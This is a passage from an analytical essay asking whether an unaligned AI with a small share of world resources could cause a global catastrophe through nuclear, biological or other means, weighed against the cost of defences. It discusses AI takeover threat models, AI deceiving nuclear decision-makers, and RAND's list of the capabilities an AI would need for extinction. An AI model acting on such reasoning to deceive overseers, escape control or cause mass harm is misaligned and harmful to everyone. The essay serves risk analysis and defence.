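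The 1% scenario already gives the majority capable aligned AI, so the thesis doesn't count against it. But if the thesis is right, the majority has to own many systems that could cause a catastrophe themselves, and any one of them could become the next unaligned AI with a small share of resources if its alignment failed.

### Has technology changed the balance before?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, thought history puts the burden of proof on people who expect AI to upset the balance between attack and defense. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the world and defenders have not eliminated them. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year has varied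 widely since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok's tentative explanation was that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it conquers and a hacker has to protect its own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes attackers more vulnerable.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replied that deaths in war do not measure the balance, which is how hard it is for one particular side to take something from another. A strong defence can raise the death toll by making wars last longer, as it may have done in the First World War. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Tabarrok's post thought that death rates mostly reflect how many people a country will sacrifice before it gives up. One of them added that changes in the balance should show up in what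 people build, since nobody would put so much of the economy online if they couldn't mostly defend it. On this view, modern encryption, which even governments probably can't break directly, is a large shift towards defence that Tabarrok's evidence doesn't capture.

This objection seems right, and it weakens Tabarrok's evidence without supporting the opposite conclusion. The balance between attack and defence may have moved often, in both directions. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes it as constantly shifting, and Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's post, gave the examples of castles, the cannons that made them obsolete, machine guns and tanks. Attempts to forecast these shifts have often failed, according to an article in War on the Rocks, which covers defence policy. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that European powers did not foresee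 how strongly machine guns and barbed wire would favour defence in the First World War. These failures are also a reason to doubt confident predictions that AI will favour attack.

O'Keefe also argued that the long-run trend matters less than it seems, because a brief advantage can be enough. Many states have destroyed others while they had the upper hand, and it didn't help the victims that the conquerors later had to defend themselves. This argument fits offensive-then-defensive scaling, where a majority that would be safe at *D* = 10 still has to get through *D* = 1, and a small holder that recognised the opportunity would have a reason to act then. Another of Tabarrok's commenters, who posts as finm, suggested, without being sure, that greater speed alone could create such a period. If attack and defence speed up in proportion, the balance stays the same, but if a person has to approve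 every repair, that fixed delay matters more as everything else gets faster.

O'Keefe found that one trend in war deaths did seem to be getting worse. The deadliest wars have killed a growing share of the world's population since 1600. A commenter offered another explanation, that wars used to be local but now draw in much of the planet at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed an estimated 4.5% of the British population but hardly affected the world total. Even the Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, far below the 15% in Bostrom's threshold for a catastrophe.

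Tabarrok's claim that attackers are also defenders is the part of his case most relevant to an attacker with few resources. Wei Dai objected in the comments that somebody who wants to destroy the world is not defending anything. Another commenter, gwern, added that some weapons are useless to a sane owner who has to live on the same planet afterwards, so their absence from history is weak evidence that nobody could build them. A commenter on O'Keefe's post similarly argued that human conquerors want somewhere habitable to live after they win, so wars between people may be a poor guide to a conflict with something that has no such need. O'Keefe agreed that this would change the calculation dramatically, but thought it still mattered how well people could defend what an AI would have to seize first, such as control of existing weapons.

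But an AI that still depended on people for power and repairs would have something to defend. The restraint Tabarrok describes can therefore apply to it until it can maintain its own equipment, if it cares whether it survives.

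## What do nuclear weapons show about destruction on a small budget?

Nuclear weapons are the only existing case in which a small share of the world's resources has bought the means to kill tens of millions of people. The nine states that own them spent $118.8 billion on them in 2025, according to an estimate by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons reported in *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). World output that year was a little under $120 trillion, so this spending was about 0.1% of it. An AI with 1% of world output could spend about ten times as much.

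North Korea has built nuclear weapons with far less money. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that it had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026. They think it had enough fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that every warhead needs, for at least 90. South Korea's central bank puts the North's economy at a little over $30 billion a year, or about 0.03% of world output. An AI with the small share of world resources considered in this debate would have more than thirty times as much.

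These percentages understate what the weapons cost, because they cover one year's spending and an arsenal takes many years to build. North Korea started up its plutonium reactor in 1986, twenty years before its first test, although it shut the reactor down for more than eight of those years under an agreement with the United States. Its government can also order people to work for almost nothing, so dollar figures understate the labour and materials it can use. Even if the true share were several times larger, it would still be far below 1%.

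### What such arsenals could do

Blast, fire and radiation would kill people at once, but famine might kill many more. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight for years if it rose above the rain clouds. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), writing in *Nature Food*, used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how six different amounts of soot would affect the food supply. The table gives their smallest case, the largest and one in between. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kilotons.

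| Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Starved by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, so they may be too high even if the soot estimates are right. They also use a world population of 6.7 billion. About 4% of that population starves in the smallest war, well below the 15% in Bostrom's threshold for a catastrophe, and about 80% starves in the largest.

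North Korea's arsenal falls between the first two rows at most. If all 60 warheads had a yield of 100 kilotons, each burned a city, and soot grew in proportion to the number of weapons, they would produce about 9 million tonnes of soot, and famine would kill roughly half a billion people. This crude interpolation rests on assumptions that favor a high death toll, yet it gives only about half the deaths Bostrom's threshold requires.

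Whether famine on this scale would follow depends on how high the soot rises. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from a war of 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million usually assumed, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather occurs, so it soon fell back to the ground and had much less effect on the climate. Alan Robock and colleagues (2019) objected that the simulated district, modelled on a suburb of Atlanta, held much less fuel than the dense cities of India and Pakistan. Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel.

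*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies report requested by Congress, did not settle the dispute. The committee traced the effects from detonation through fire, smoke and climate to crops and societies. It found large uncertainties along the way, including how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and recommended that research groups run their models on the same cases and compare the results.

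The dispute matters a great deal for the claim that a small budget is enough, because the direct deaths in the table stay below 15% of humanity even in the largest war. If the Los Alamos result holds for real cities, a small arsenal could cause one of the worst disasters in history but would be unlikely to kill a billion people, unless it did so through the breakdown of trade and medicine.

### Why an AI could not copy North Korea

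A state spends this money under conditions that an AI would not have. Fissile material is the hardest part to get, since nobody sells it openly and producing it takes large industrial plants, which outsiders tend to notice. Kristensen and Korda base their estimates largely on what they can observe of each country's forces and on how much fissile material it has probably made. They can do this even for North Korea, one of the most secretive countries. In 2025, satellite photographs showed new construction at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, and independent analysts identified a possible missile base in Belarus while Russia was still building it.

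The work is also slow, even for states with decades of practice. Kristensen and Korda report that the next American land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed. An AI might design weapons faster than these programmes do, and it could settle for much cruder ones. But it would still need to build plants and run them long enough to accumulate material, and the longer that took, the greater the chance that someone would find it.

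North Korea's nuclear programme survived after other countries discovered it. The country was protected by its army, its artillery within range of Seoul, and a powerful neighbour that did not want it to collapse. Iraq and Syria had less protection, and Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. An unaligned AI caught enriching uranium would have no territory of its own and no ally with a reason to defend it, unless it had first persuaded or tricked a government into sheltering it.

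Money is therefore not the main obstacle to a nuclear arsenal for an actor with a small share of the world's resources. The low cost shares are good evidence that mass destruction can be cheap for an actor nobody stops, but weak evidence about what an AI could buy while hiding from nearly everyone. A weapon that needed neither rare material nor a visible plant would be easier to build in secret.

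### Using weapons that others already own

An AI with a small share of the world's resources would not have to build nuclear weapons if it could get their present owners to fire them. Kristensen and Korda count 12,187 warheads worldwide. About 9,745 are in military stockpiles, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of these are on ballistic missiles at high alert. Other people have already paid for them, so the AI's share of resources would matter much less than its ability to mislead decision-makers or break into the systems they rely on. The majority would then have to defend the people and procedures that can order a launch, as well as the sensors and analysts that report an attack.

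RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear use. A government could deliberately put AI into the decision chain. AI could deceive the people in that chain, either with propaganda about an adversary or with false technical data. Or AI could gain control without authorisation. RAND concluded that AI could not cause nuclear use "at present" because of strict safeguards in command and control, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). RAND added that this could change if governments brought AI into the decision chain or if AI gained unauthorised access.

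Some of that change has begun, though apparently not in the most dangerous roles. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems. Analysts assume that it mostly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and does not choose targets or advise leaders in a crisis. They have to assume this because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret.

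In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls the agreement modest in scope but a possible foundation for more. The agreement covers two of the nine nuclear-armed states. It also does little about deception, since a president who orders a launch because of a false report has still made a human decision. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* describes six ways that AI used in, around or against nuclear command could make escalation more likely.

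Several features of today's arsenals would make a provocation or a false alarm harder to handle. Five states have missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a country under attack may not know which kind is coming. Some missiles carry several warheads, each with its own target, and one such missile can destroy the weapons in up to ten silos. Leaders who fear losing their missiles this way have a reason to launch first. New START, the last treaty that required the United States and Russia to exchange data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

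People have so far stopped such situations from ending in nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and Kristensen and Korda write that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. This record offers limited comfort because Petrov faced a malfunction, whereas a capable AI could adapt its deception to what an officer expected to see and try more than one channel at once.

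In the earlier game, the nine nuclear-armed states would be nine vital targets. If the majority spread its 99 units evenly over them, the lottery formula would give an attacker with one unit about an 8% chance. The majority actually spends far less than its whole budget on this, but the calculation also understates the value of inexpensive defences. It costs little to require more than one source of warning, or a longer wait before anyone can launch. China still stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. But each of the nine governments decides these things for itself, so the majority's combined wealth doesn't ensure that all of them adopt such defences.

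The targets are not equally important either. The United States and Russia own almost 86% of all warheads, and only a war involving at least one of them could come near the outcome in the table's last row. A nuclear war would also wreck many of the power stations and chip factories that an AI would need if it wanted to rule afterwards.

### RAND's study of extinction

In the RAND study, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician analysed how AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate climate change to kill every human being. They did not play any wargames, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) described the study that way. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explained in Scientific American that they asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

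Human extinction would require killing almost everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer wrote that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, an attacker would have to kill about 99.9999% of humanity.

Vermeer's team judged that even if AI could launch every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. This judgment depends on the size of today's arsenals. Dr Geist, a RAND researcher whom The Debrief quoted from a panel discussion, agreed that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction, but thought a country could build an arsenal that plausibly would "if it really wanted to".

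The study could not determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause human extinction, but could not rule it out. Vermeer's article went further and called pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves. An AI would have to reach them after most of the people who ran its power stations and data centres were dead. By then, according to the study, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly have shut down.

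Ordinary global warming didn't qualify as an extinction threat, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and Vermeer wrote that a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave nowhere habitable. Vermeer and coauthors called this a true extinction threat that might falsify their hypothesis that no such scenario exists, though they admitted it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The quantity is less than the world's yearly output of plastic, around 400 million tonnes. An actor with 1% of an industry that size would make 4 million tonnes a year and need 75 years to reach 300 million. It would have to hide both the factories and the warming throughout, so at today's scale of industry this is a poor plan for an actor with few resources.

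The study lists four things that an AI would need in all three scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but thought it plausible that someone could build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. A trillion dollars a year would help with the second and third by buying factories and robots, and would pay for some of the help in the fourth. The money would not keep the AI hidden, and large purchases might expose it.

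The paper also recognises that an attacker could combine methods, so that no single one had to kill everybody, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The study counts only extinction, which is its main limitation for the question of a global catastrophe. It would class a nuclear war that starved five billion people as a failed attempt. It also considered any tools that AI might hypothetically have, so it gives little indication of what AI could do with a particular share of resources.

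The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) criticised it on other grounds. The Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, saw no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. It also argued that an AI could first take control, which requires far fewer deaths, and then take its time causing extinction. It cited the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. One reader replied that this changed the question, because RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone.

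The first criticism is fair, since a survey of three methods cannot rule out a fourth. The second identifies a real gap in the study but has less force when applied to an actor with a small share of resources. The Dutch surrendered to a much larger country whose army had already overrun most of their territory, and they had good reason to expect more bombing. An AI outnumbered 99 to 1 would have to convince the world that more attacks would follow.

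## Could a small holder cause a global catastrophe with a biological weapon?

If each case of a contagious disease leads to two more, 33 rounds of infection turn one case into more than 8 billion, and whoever started it needs no further resources after the first case. But somebody has to make and deliver every dose of medicine. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* notes that the US government has spent most of its budget for such emergencies on one drug or vaccine at a time, and that each can take years to develop and cost billions of dollars. People on both sides of the debate therefore treat biology as the hardest case for the aligned majority.

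Diseases have killed more than 15% of large populations before. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) write that severe attacks might approach the worst plagues in history, such as the Black Death and the epidemics in Mesoamerica after Europeans arrived. Those plagues were regional, so none met Bostrom's threshold for the whole world. Even the worst plagues left many survivors, so there is no similar precedent for extinction, and RAND's earlier study could not determine whether a pathogen could kill everyone.

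### What attackers have managed so far

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. It also ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government, according to Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*. The cult had trained scientists and a lot of money, but its biological attacks killed nobody. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes the cult's difficulties, drawing on interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

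The cult's record shows that money alone does not buy a working weapon. It is weaker evidence about an AI that outperforms the best human scientists, because such an AI might not make the same mistakes, and NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that there are few cases to learn from. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult, and it remained free to carry out the subway attack. The risk of capture limits how much an attacker gains by trying again, but that risk may be lower after a failed biological attack, because the police have little reason to investigate if nobody falls ill.

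*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of a kind that worries biosecurity experts. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks without human guidance. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

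Too few people succeeded for the trial to estimate AI's effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of people without AI and 40% of those with it would succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

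Other results suggest a modest benefit. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, people with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tended to get further before they failed. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the people with AI grew less confident in its help over the weeks.

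Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. The models are now more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder.

Newer models may offer more help to people who already have skills and money. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Although Anthropic was assessing its own product, its judgment about well-resourced attackers matters more for this debate than the trial does, because an actor with more than a trillion dollars a year could employ experts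 instead of relying on beginners.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has an ending in which an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030. It secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the AI 2027 scenario gives its AI almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are now. He thought this contradicted the scenario's forecast that medicine will have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

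His defences start with technologies already in development. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light would clean the air. Automatic tests would alert people to an infection within hours, and other sensors would monitor for unknown viruses, so a disease could hardly spread worldwide unnoticed. New treatments would strengthen the immune system broadly against infections. If technology advanced as fast as the scenario assumes, he expected people to wear devices that could make and inject a treatment immediately.

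Buterin argued that an AI facing these defences could not count on wiping everyone out, but he did not claim that they would prevent mass death. He wrote that an all-out biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous and that humans would not win it cleanly either. He thought a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking.

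A small holder has less to lose than Consensus-1 had, but it is much more likely to lose it, because the survivors of an attack that fell short of extinction would still vastly outmatch it. However, an AI that regarded a billion deaths as a success would not see an attack that killed that many as a failure, so deterrence protects against attempts at extinction better than against attempts at mass killing.

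Buterin named three preconditions for the defences to work:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the attacker does not control all of them.
- The attacker cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
- The attacker does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thought the first condition might or might not be met, and spent much of the essay arguing that the other two are achievable. The conditions are easier to meet when the attacker has only 1% of the world's resources. The first and third nearly follow from the assumption that the majority controls the other 99%, although a small holder might still persuade many people that there was nothing to fear.

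The second depends on software. Buterin expected developers to eventually find nearly all serious flaws before they release a program, at least in the systems that keep people alive, but admitted that he was more optimistic than most experts. The earlier example with 1,000 flaws showed that a much weaker attacker can keep a few to itself for a long time. Some of his biological defences, such as masks and simple air filters that need only a fan and electricity, have little to do with software. Networks of sensors and automated medicine are more exposed to hacking.

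Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* applies better to this debate, where the majority has capable AI that works for it, than to the scenario itself. In *AI 2027* the best AI systems are all on the same side, so the systems that people asked to build defences might build faulty ones on purpose, which is a serious problem for his reply.

### The arithmetic of an 18-fold reduction

Buterin estimated that the defences he proposed would together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20. He suggested a factor of 4 from cleaner air, 3 from infected people learning immediately that they should stay away from others, and 1.5 from even a crude boost to the immune system. These multiply to 18.

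Buterin concluded that no existing airborne disease could then spread, not even measles. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would lower that to between 0.67 and 1, so an outbreak would shrink or, at worst, stay level. But a 10-fold cut, the lower end of Buterin's range, would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would still spread.

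Multiplying the three factors also assumes that each defence removes the same fraction of whatever infections the others leave, which may not be true. If infected people stay at home, for example, cleaner air at their workplaces prevents fewer infections. If all three defences prevented the same infections, the total reduction would be only 4-fold.

The reduction in infections also depends on how widely the defences are used. Suppose they cut infections 18-fold where they are present, as Buterin describes, but 10% of infections happen where there are none, such as in crowded homes or in countries that cannot afford them. The fraction of infections that remains is then 0.1 + 0.9/18, or 15%, which is a reduction of less than 7-fold.

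The table applies these reductions to a disease as contagious as measles. The last column uses a standard formula from epidemiology, *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), where *z* is the share of people eventually infected and *R* is the number of people each case infects at the start. The formula assumes that nobody is immune, everyone mixes evenly, and people do not change their behaviour as the disease spreads.

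| Reduction | New infections per case | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 to 18 | nearly everyone |
| 4-fold (complete overlap) | 3 to 4.5 | 94% to 99% |
| 6.7-fold (10% of infections escape) | 1.8 to 2.7 | 73% to 92% |
| 10-fold | 1.2 to 1.8 | 31% to 73% |
| 18-fold | 0.67 to 1 | outbreaks do not grow |

Defences that slow a disease without stopping it can still save a great many lives. With no defences, a disease that killed 15% of the people it infected would meet Bostrom's threshold. If defences kept infections to 31% of the population, the disease would have to kill almost half of those infected to meet it.

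Slower spread also gives people more time to make medicines. If each case infects 12 people, a disease grows from 1,000 cases to 100 million in about five rounds of infection. At 1.2 people per case, it needs about 63 rounds. If each round takes 12 days, as is typical for measles, this growth takes two years instead of two months. The first Covid vaccines took less than a year to develop. At the more contagious end of the range, a 10-fold cut in infections per case lengthens the growth from seven weeks to about eight months, which might not be enough time.

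The largest change comes when *R*, the average number of people each case infects, falls below one. Each person the attacker infects directly then leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cases, including their own, which is about three when *R* is 0.67. To infect 1.2 billion people, the attacker would have to infect about 400 million of them directly. An attacker with 1% of the world's resources can no longer rely on its victims to spread the disease without limit, and again needs resources roughly in proportion to the damage it causes. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the defence becomes saturated at this point.

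A weapon might be more contagious than measles, which would require a larger reduction. *The Four Pillars*, a plan from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that there must be a limit to how contagious any disease spread by breath can be, because a person can only breathe out so many particles. If so, a good enough barrier would work even against diseases that nobody has thought of.

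### What broad defences would cost

*The Four Pillars* argues that developing a separate medicine for each disease is doomed against a determined adversary, who can choose a disease that has no medicine or alter one that does. It recommends defences that work against almost anything people can inhale: good respirators, buildings with clean air, and monitoring that can detect an unknown pathogen. The fourth pillar is medicine for the specific disease, which comes later, once people have survived long enough to develop it.

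Respirators are reusable rubber masks with filters. *The Four Pillars* assumes each removes at least 99% of particles from the air passing through it. If the respirators also filter exhaled air, two people wearing them have 10,000-fold protection from each other. According to the plan, this might be enough to stop transmission even in the worst case.

Patel and colleagues set a stricter requirement for a very contagious and lethal disease. They multiply the protection from the infected person's mask, the protection from the other person's mask, and the number of times the room's air is cleaned each hour. The product has to reach 100,000. They assume that each mask gives 200-fold protection, so the two together give 40,000-fold protection and the air needs cleaning 2.5 times an hour. If poor fit halved the protection of each mask, the air would need cleaning 10 times an hour.

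They estimate that 16 million Americans do work that has to continue in person, such as supplying food, water and power. Cleaning the air in all their workplaces would take about 10 million simple filter units. The table compares the costs of the two plans for the United States.

| Defence | Patel and colleagues | *The Four Pillars* |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators | 16 million for $400–800 million | 30 million for under $500 million |
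| Clean air indoors | 10 million filter units for $0.5–1 billion | research on emergency conversions of buildings, $5–10 million a year |
| Early detection | two systems for about $260 million a year | under $100 million a year |

The estimates are rough, and the two plans are not entirely independent, since Open Philanthropy helped pay for the RAND report. Patel and colleagues also leave out the cost of storing equipment and replacing old stock. But the sums are tiny compared with the majority's resources. If the cost of the RAND plan's masks and filters grew in proportion to population, equipping the whole world would cost $22–43 billion. The nine nuclear-armed states spent nearly three times the higher figure on nuclear weapons in 2025.

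These plans aim first to keep society running, so they protect better against extinction than against mass death. The 16 million workers are about 5% of Americans, and Patel and colleagues count the workforce as intact if fewer than half of them become infected. Most other people would have to stay at home until medicines arrived. A country could meet that goal and still lose millions of people, although it would probably avoid a collapse of food and power supplies that might kill many more.

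Early detection is necessary because people will not wear masks against a disease they don't know about. Patel and colleagues want to detect a silent disease before it has infected 1% of the population. In their example, infections double every 1.6 days, so they would rise from 1% to 50% of the population in nine days, leaving very little time to hand out masks. *The Four Pillars* aims for detection at 0.1% and assumes a doubling time of three days, which would give almost a month before infections reach 50%.

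*The Four Pillars* also suggests that AI should favour the defender here in the long run, because it ought to be easier to recognise that something is dangerous than to design it. This seems plausible if somebody is already collecting and analysing samples widely. But Patel and colleagues point out that detecting an unfamiliar pathogen doesn't show how harmful it is. A government might also hesitate to lock down a country over an infection that had not yet made anybody ill.

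Most of these defences do not yet exist at the necessary scale. Patel and colleagues knew of no evidence that the United States has enough suitable respirators or air cleaners. US monitoring programmes are fragmented, and some of their funding depends on emergencies. Britain has announced a hospital-based system that would look for unknown pathogens in patients with severe respiratory infections. Disposable masks are easier to find, but according to an analysis cited in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), they would not protect indoor workers well enough against a disease as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 flu.

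Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the plan could reduce the risk from the worst biological catastrophes by at least half, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him. *The Four Pillars* says the plan's first three parts might be ready by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The plan aims to make respirators available to most of the world's critical workers within 24 hours, which depends on distribution as much as on money. The RAND analysis assumes a nearly ideal response, in which officials act quickly and the public cooperates. The majority might therefore be able to afford its defences but fail to deploy them in time.

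### Why biology may still favour the attacker

Hendrycks and colleagues say in *Superintelligence Strategy* that biology favours attack, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says the attacker may have the advantage there. The disagreement with Buterin is smaller than it looks. A new disease has a large advantage over a cure that nobody has started to develop, and *The Four Pillars* accepts this when it rejects preparing a medicine for every threat. The disease's advantage over masks and clean air is much less certain, because these work even when nobody knows what the disease is.

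Barriers only help if people have them before the attack. If a small holder attacked this year, stockpiles would be nearly empty, and the majority's greater wealth would help little in the first weeks. If the majority first spent some of that wealth on a few years of serious preparation, the same attack might kill far fewer people.

Mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life, could defeat even good preparations of this kind. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise one and that it could persist in the environment, infecting plants and animals as well as people. *The Four Pillars* says that in the worst case, if the response were inadequate, mirror life could threaten humanity's existence. It expects less extreme pathogens to cause hundreds of millions or billions of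 casualties.

Buterin said that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life. He thought mirror life could not produce the sudden, complete victory in *AI 2027*, and that it was easier to see how to defend against it. The three factors in his calculation would not apply directly, since they concern infections that spread from person to person. If people were infected by outdoor air, quarantine would protect nobody, and a filter on an infected person's mask would not help those nearby.

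People would instead need sealed shelters with filtered air, perhaps for a year or longer, and the workers who supplied them would need far better protection outdoors than a respirator provides. Patel and colleagues think such shelters are plausible but recommend research and prototypes before any large programme. Finland and Switzerland already have shelters for their whole populations that can keep out biological threats for as long as the food lasts. The two countries have roughly 15 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population, which is far more than the few thousand that might be enough for the species to recover.

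## What if future technology makes destruction far cheaper, or defence far stronger?

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) writes that some of the scientists who now warn about mirror life were working towards it until recently, and stopped once they understood the danger. A list of ways to cause a catastrophe with few resources, made a few years earlier, would probably have left out mirror life. A list made today may have similar gaps, and there may also be defences that nobody has thought of. Both sides of the debate about whether an AI with a small share of resources could cause a catastrophe therefore rely partly on guesses about inventions that don't exist.

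### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People cannot uninvent a technology once they have it.

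Bostrom's main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real nuclear bombs need scarce fissile material, but Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have made one from a battery, some metal and some glass. Szilard could have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had banned physics, people would have wondered why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, many cities lie in ruins, nobody uses electricity or glass, and the authorities execute people on the spot for keeping forbidden materials. In the pessimistic ending, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

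Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the world's condition today, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

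An invention can put the world in this position by being extremely easy to use or extremely destructive. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction. If the same five people could spend the year making a disease that killed billions, he would expect civilisation to fall within a few years, because only one such group has to succeed.

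He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. Stopping technological development completely would mean ending invention almost everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. General protection against inventions that let individuals kill millions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before the invention was made. Narrower measures could give partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own the machines.

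The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Bostrom with two milder proposals. One is to map possible technologies to show in advance where the dangerous ones are. The other is to shrink the residual by deradicalising people.

### One AI in place of the residual

Bostrom expects somebody to use a weapon that is easy to build, because so many people would be able to. If a million people could build one, and each had a one in a million chance of wanting to use it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them wanted to. A single unaligned AI that was willing to cause a catastrophe could use the weapon even if no person wanted to, and no deradicalisation programme would change its goals.

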